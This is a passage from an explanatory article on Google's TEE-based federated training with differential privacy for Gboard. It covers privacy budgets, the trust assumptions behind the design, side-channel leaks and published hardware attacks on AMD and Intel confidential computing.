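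Both systems had 19.5 million places to fill, so each contributing device took part 2.3 times on average in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one. The new system also gave no extra weight to phones that were available more often.

The paper gives its privacy budgets in *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP). A training method M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every α > 1,

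D_α(M(S) ‖ M(S′)) ≤ ρα

D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Larger values of α give more weight to rare outcomes that would expose a contributor. A smaller ρ means better privacy, and the ρ values of successive releases add up. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so a budget of ρ converts to μ = √(2ρ).

Google tested an English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The table's μ values and true-positive rates follow from the paper's privacy budgets.

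| | Previous production model | Model trained in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| μ | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | 11.6% | 4.7% |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The budget of 0.641 already assumes the same noise method, so a better method doesn't explain the gap. Some earlier Gboard models had much smaller budgets, down to 0.0144 according to the 2024 paper, but users had to trust that Google's server added the noise.

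Most of the gain seems to come from better scheduling. Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can space each device's appearances as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training the English model, a device took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, compared with up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart, in the old system. For a privacy budget of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 and the old one would have needed 9.54. Any server that held everyone's data could use the same schedule, but the trusted hardware makes it more acceptable for a server to collect that data.

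The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, and the experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines.

### What the operator still sees

The encrypted uploads are kept in ordinary storage, and the training program has to request the ones it needs for each round. The operator delivers them, so it sees which uploads each round uses but not what they contain.

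The privacy accounting therefore can't include the reduction in μ from random sampling, so the provable budget is larger than it would be if the selection were secret. Daly and colleagues suggest verifiably shuffling the uploads or requesting more than the program will use. For example, if the program fetched 65,000 uploads and used a random 6,500 of them, the operator would know only that each had a 10% chance of being in the round. This would require moving ten times as much data, and the program's memory activity might still reveal the selection.

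### Who has to be trusted instead

Clients no longer need to trust the operator to add noise and ignore the raw data, but they do have to trust several other parties. The chip maker could certify a false signing key, so Cheu and colleagues assume that it doesn't collude with the operator. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold if either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform, so a breach would require both a hardware fault and an operator, employee or intruder willing to exploit it.

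The key service is the most sensitive piece of software because a phone checks only this service and relies on it to verify all the others. A fault that released keys to the wrong program would bypass every later protection.

Outsiders also need to inspect the log, because a phone can't judge whether a program adds enough noise. The phone checks that the policy is in the log and has Google's signature, so it would accept a bad policy that Google had signed. Open code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, as Cebere and colleagues showed when they found 13 violations in open-source privacy libraries. The design allows phones to demand a second signature from an independent auditor, which would stop some bad policies before phones accept them. Google's production system did not use this option when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025.

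The independent non-profit that runs the log could undermine the system by giving phones a false proof that a secret policy is public. Phones also can't yet prove what code they are running, so users still depend on the app to carry out these checks.

Some of the program may stay secret even from auditors, such as a company's own model settings or a private function that processes each person's data. Differential privacy still holds if that function sees only one person's data at a time and keeps nothing between runs, because the public code then limits each person's influence and adds noise. If the function could remember earlier inputs, it could copy one person's data into many people's outputs, and the limit would no longer cap that person's total influence.

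### How Meta and Apple use such hardware

Meta's Papaya system computes updates on the phone and uses Intel's older SGX technology only to combine them, so an attacker who broke into the enclave would see the updates but not the raw training data. Eichner and colleagues note that, unlike Google's system, Papaya doesn't let outsiders verify its processing.

Apple's federated system encrypts uploads with new keys for each round and adds up the contributions in memory with differential privacy. Eichner and colleagues report that Apple has not published the phone or server code. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp both use protected servers, but they run language models to answer users' requests and do not train on federated data.

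### Side channels

Even a program that keeps its data encrypted can leak information through its timing, memory use or traffic, which researchers call side channels. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found several in Google's own platform. They studied statistical queries, not model training.

In one example, a machine counts which apps people use on which type of phone and sends an encrypted table of counts to another machine. The attacker fills the table with fake users (sybils) who all use Android, including one who uses Reddit. If the target also uses Reddit on Android, the program only raises an existing count, and the message is 190 bytes long. If the target uses Reddit on an iPhone, the program adds a row, and the message grows to 217 bytes. Anyone watching the network can tell the two cases apart without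 decrypting anything, and the noise added to the final counts doesn't hide the difference.

Google's repair is to add a random amount of padding. If one person can change the length by at most Δ bytes, the program adds

padding = max(0, τ + η),  with η ~ Laplace(Δ/ε) and τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) · ln(1/(2δ))

The Laplace distribution is symmetric around zero, so it can produce negative values, but padding can't shorten a message. The shift τ makes a negative total very unlikely. With Δ = 27, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the padding averages about 257 bytes, so the difference of 27 bytes no longer identifies the target's phone with any confidence. In practice, Δ can be larger because the program has to allow for the longest permitted names. In tests, the relative overhead halved each time the number of rows doubled.

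This padding gives the message length its own differential privacy guarantee. An attacker who sees both the length and the final counts learns something from each, so a full accounting has to add the two privacy losses.

Memory use leaks information in a similar way, because many programs enlarge a table whenever it reaches a fixed size. An attacker can use sybils to fill the table to just below that size, then watch whether the target's contribution makes it grow. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising the size at which the table grows.

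| Side channel | What the attacker observes | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Size of encrypted messages between machines | Repaired with random padding |
| Memory allocation | How much memory the program uses | Repair proposed |
| Message timing | When machines communicate | Open |
| Data access | Where the program reads and writes data | Open |
| Code access | Where the program gets its instructions | Open |
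| Data changes | Which encrypted memory contents change | Open |

Message length is probably less of a problem for training, because updates to the same model normally have the same size. Memory access patterns could be a bigger problem. A language model looks up a row of numbers for each word, so an operator who can trace memory accesses might learn something about which words a person typed. Side channels could also leak the noise.

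Chip makers leave much of this problem to software developers. In *SNPeek* (2026), a security bulletin about a toolkit that traces such leaks, AMD places all the techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It points to features in its newer Zen 5 processors that hide encrypted memory contents and some performance counters, and otherwise advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Eichner and colleagues also left side channels out of their first version's threat model, so neither the chip nor the design was guaranteed to protect against them.

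### Attacks on the hardware

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that became public in November 2026 and need no physical access. Mior targets the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP, when a security processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich redirected those entries to a graphics card, which left part of the real table empty. The hypervisor could then switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also made a malicious virtual machine produce an attestation report containing the hash of a harmless one.

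Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's threat model allows for an attacker who controls both. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor and reads data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache after a failed start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but had modified the machine to pause at the right moment.

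AMD treats both as flaws to fix. It lists chip-level fixes dated 12 August 2026, and it planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Google's access policies can require a minimum firmware version, so the key service can refuse machines that lack a fix. This check works only if the attestation report gives the true firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts the secret seed from which the attestation key is derived on AMD's older Milan processors. An attacker with that seed could probably sign reports that falsely claim up-to-date firmware.

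Physical attacks are harder to rule out. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers attached a device to a server's memory connections and extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP (The Hacker News, 2025). In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board, with $159 in parts, that blocks chosen writes to memory. Memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't verify that it is current, so the processor decrypts the old contents and continues. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to replace the recorded hash of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted program, and the system then issued a valid attestation report for their machine. In TDX's default mode, they could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. An attacker needs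 brief physical access once, to install the board, and can do the rest through software.

The chip makers exclude such attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel takes the same position on earlier attacks through the memory connections. But AMD has made exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for a different physical attack that the company also considers out of scope.

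| Attack | Access needed | Within the chip maker's threat model? | Within the threat model of Google's 2024 design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS | Yes | No |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD issued fixes | No |
| Side channels traced by SNPeek | Hypervisor | No | No |
| TEE.fail | Physical | No | No |
| DDRop | Brief physical visit, then software | No, as a physical attack | No |

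Eichner and colleagues openly exclude physical attacks, because these require skill and have no known defence, and processor flaws, because the first version could not withstand them. The skill required is now a weaker reason, since a working device costs $159 in parts and its designers have published the plans. Excluding physical attacks also matters more here than in an ordinary cloud service, because clients want protection from the operator itself, and if it runs its own data centre, its technicians have physical access every day.

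A forged report would defeat Google's public checks as well. An operator could run a program that copies the decryption keys and send phones a report containing the genuine key service's hash. The phones would find that hash in the log and encrypt their data for the fake service, while auditors would see only the genuine program.

The connection to a protected machine can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker can let the client verify a legitimate server but divert the client's data to a compromised one. None of the seven tested ways of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, and the affected systems include Meta's Private Processing. Google's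 phones encrypt each upload with a key that the attestation authenticates, so diverting the upload alone would not let the attacker read it.

TEEs still make spying much harder than on an ordinary server, because an attacker has to tamper with firmware, exploit a side channel or install a device. But the clients add no noise of their own, so if the attack succeeds, μ has no limit. Eichner and colleagues want to combine TEEs with cryptographic protocols that divide the computation among several parties. If each phone split its data between an AMD machine at one company and an Intel machine at another, an attacker would have to break into both.
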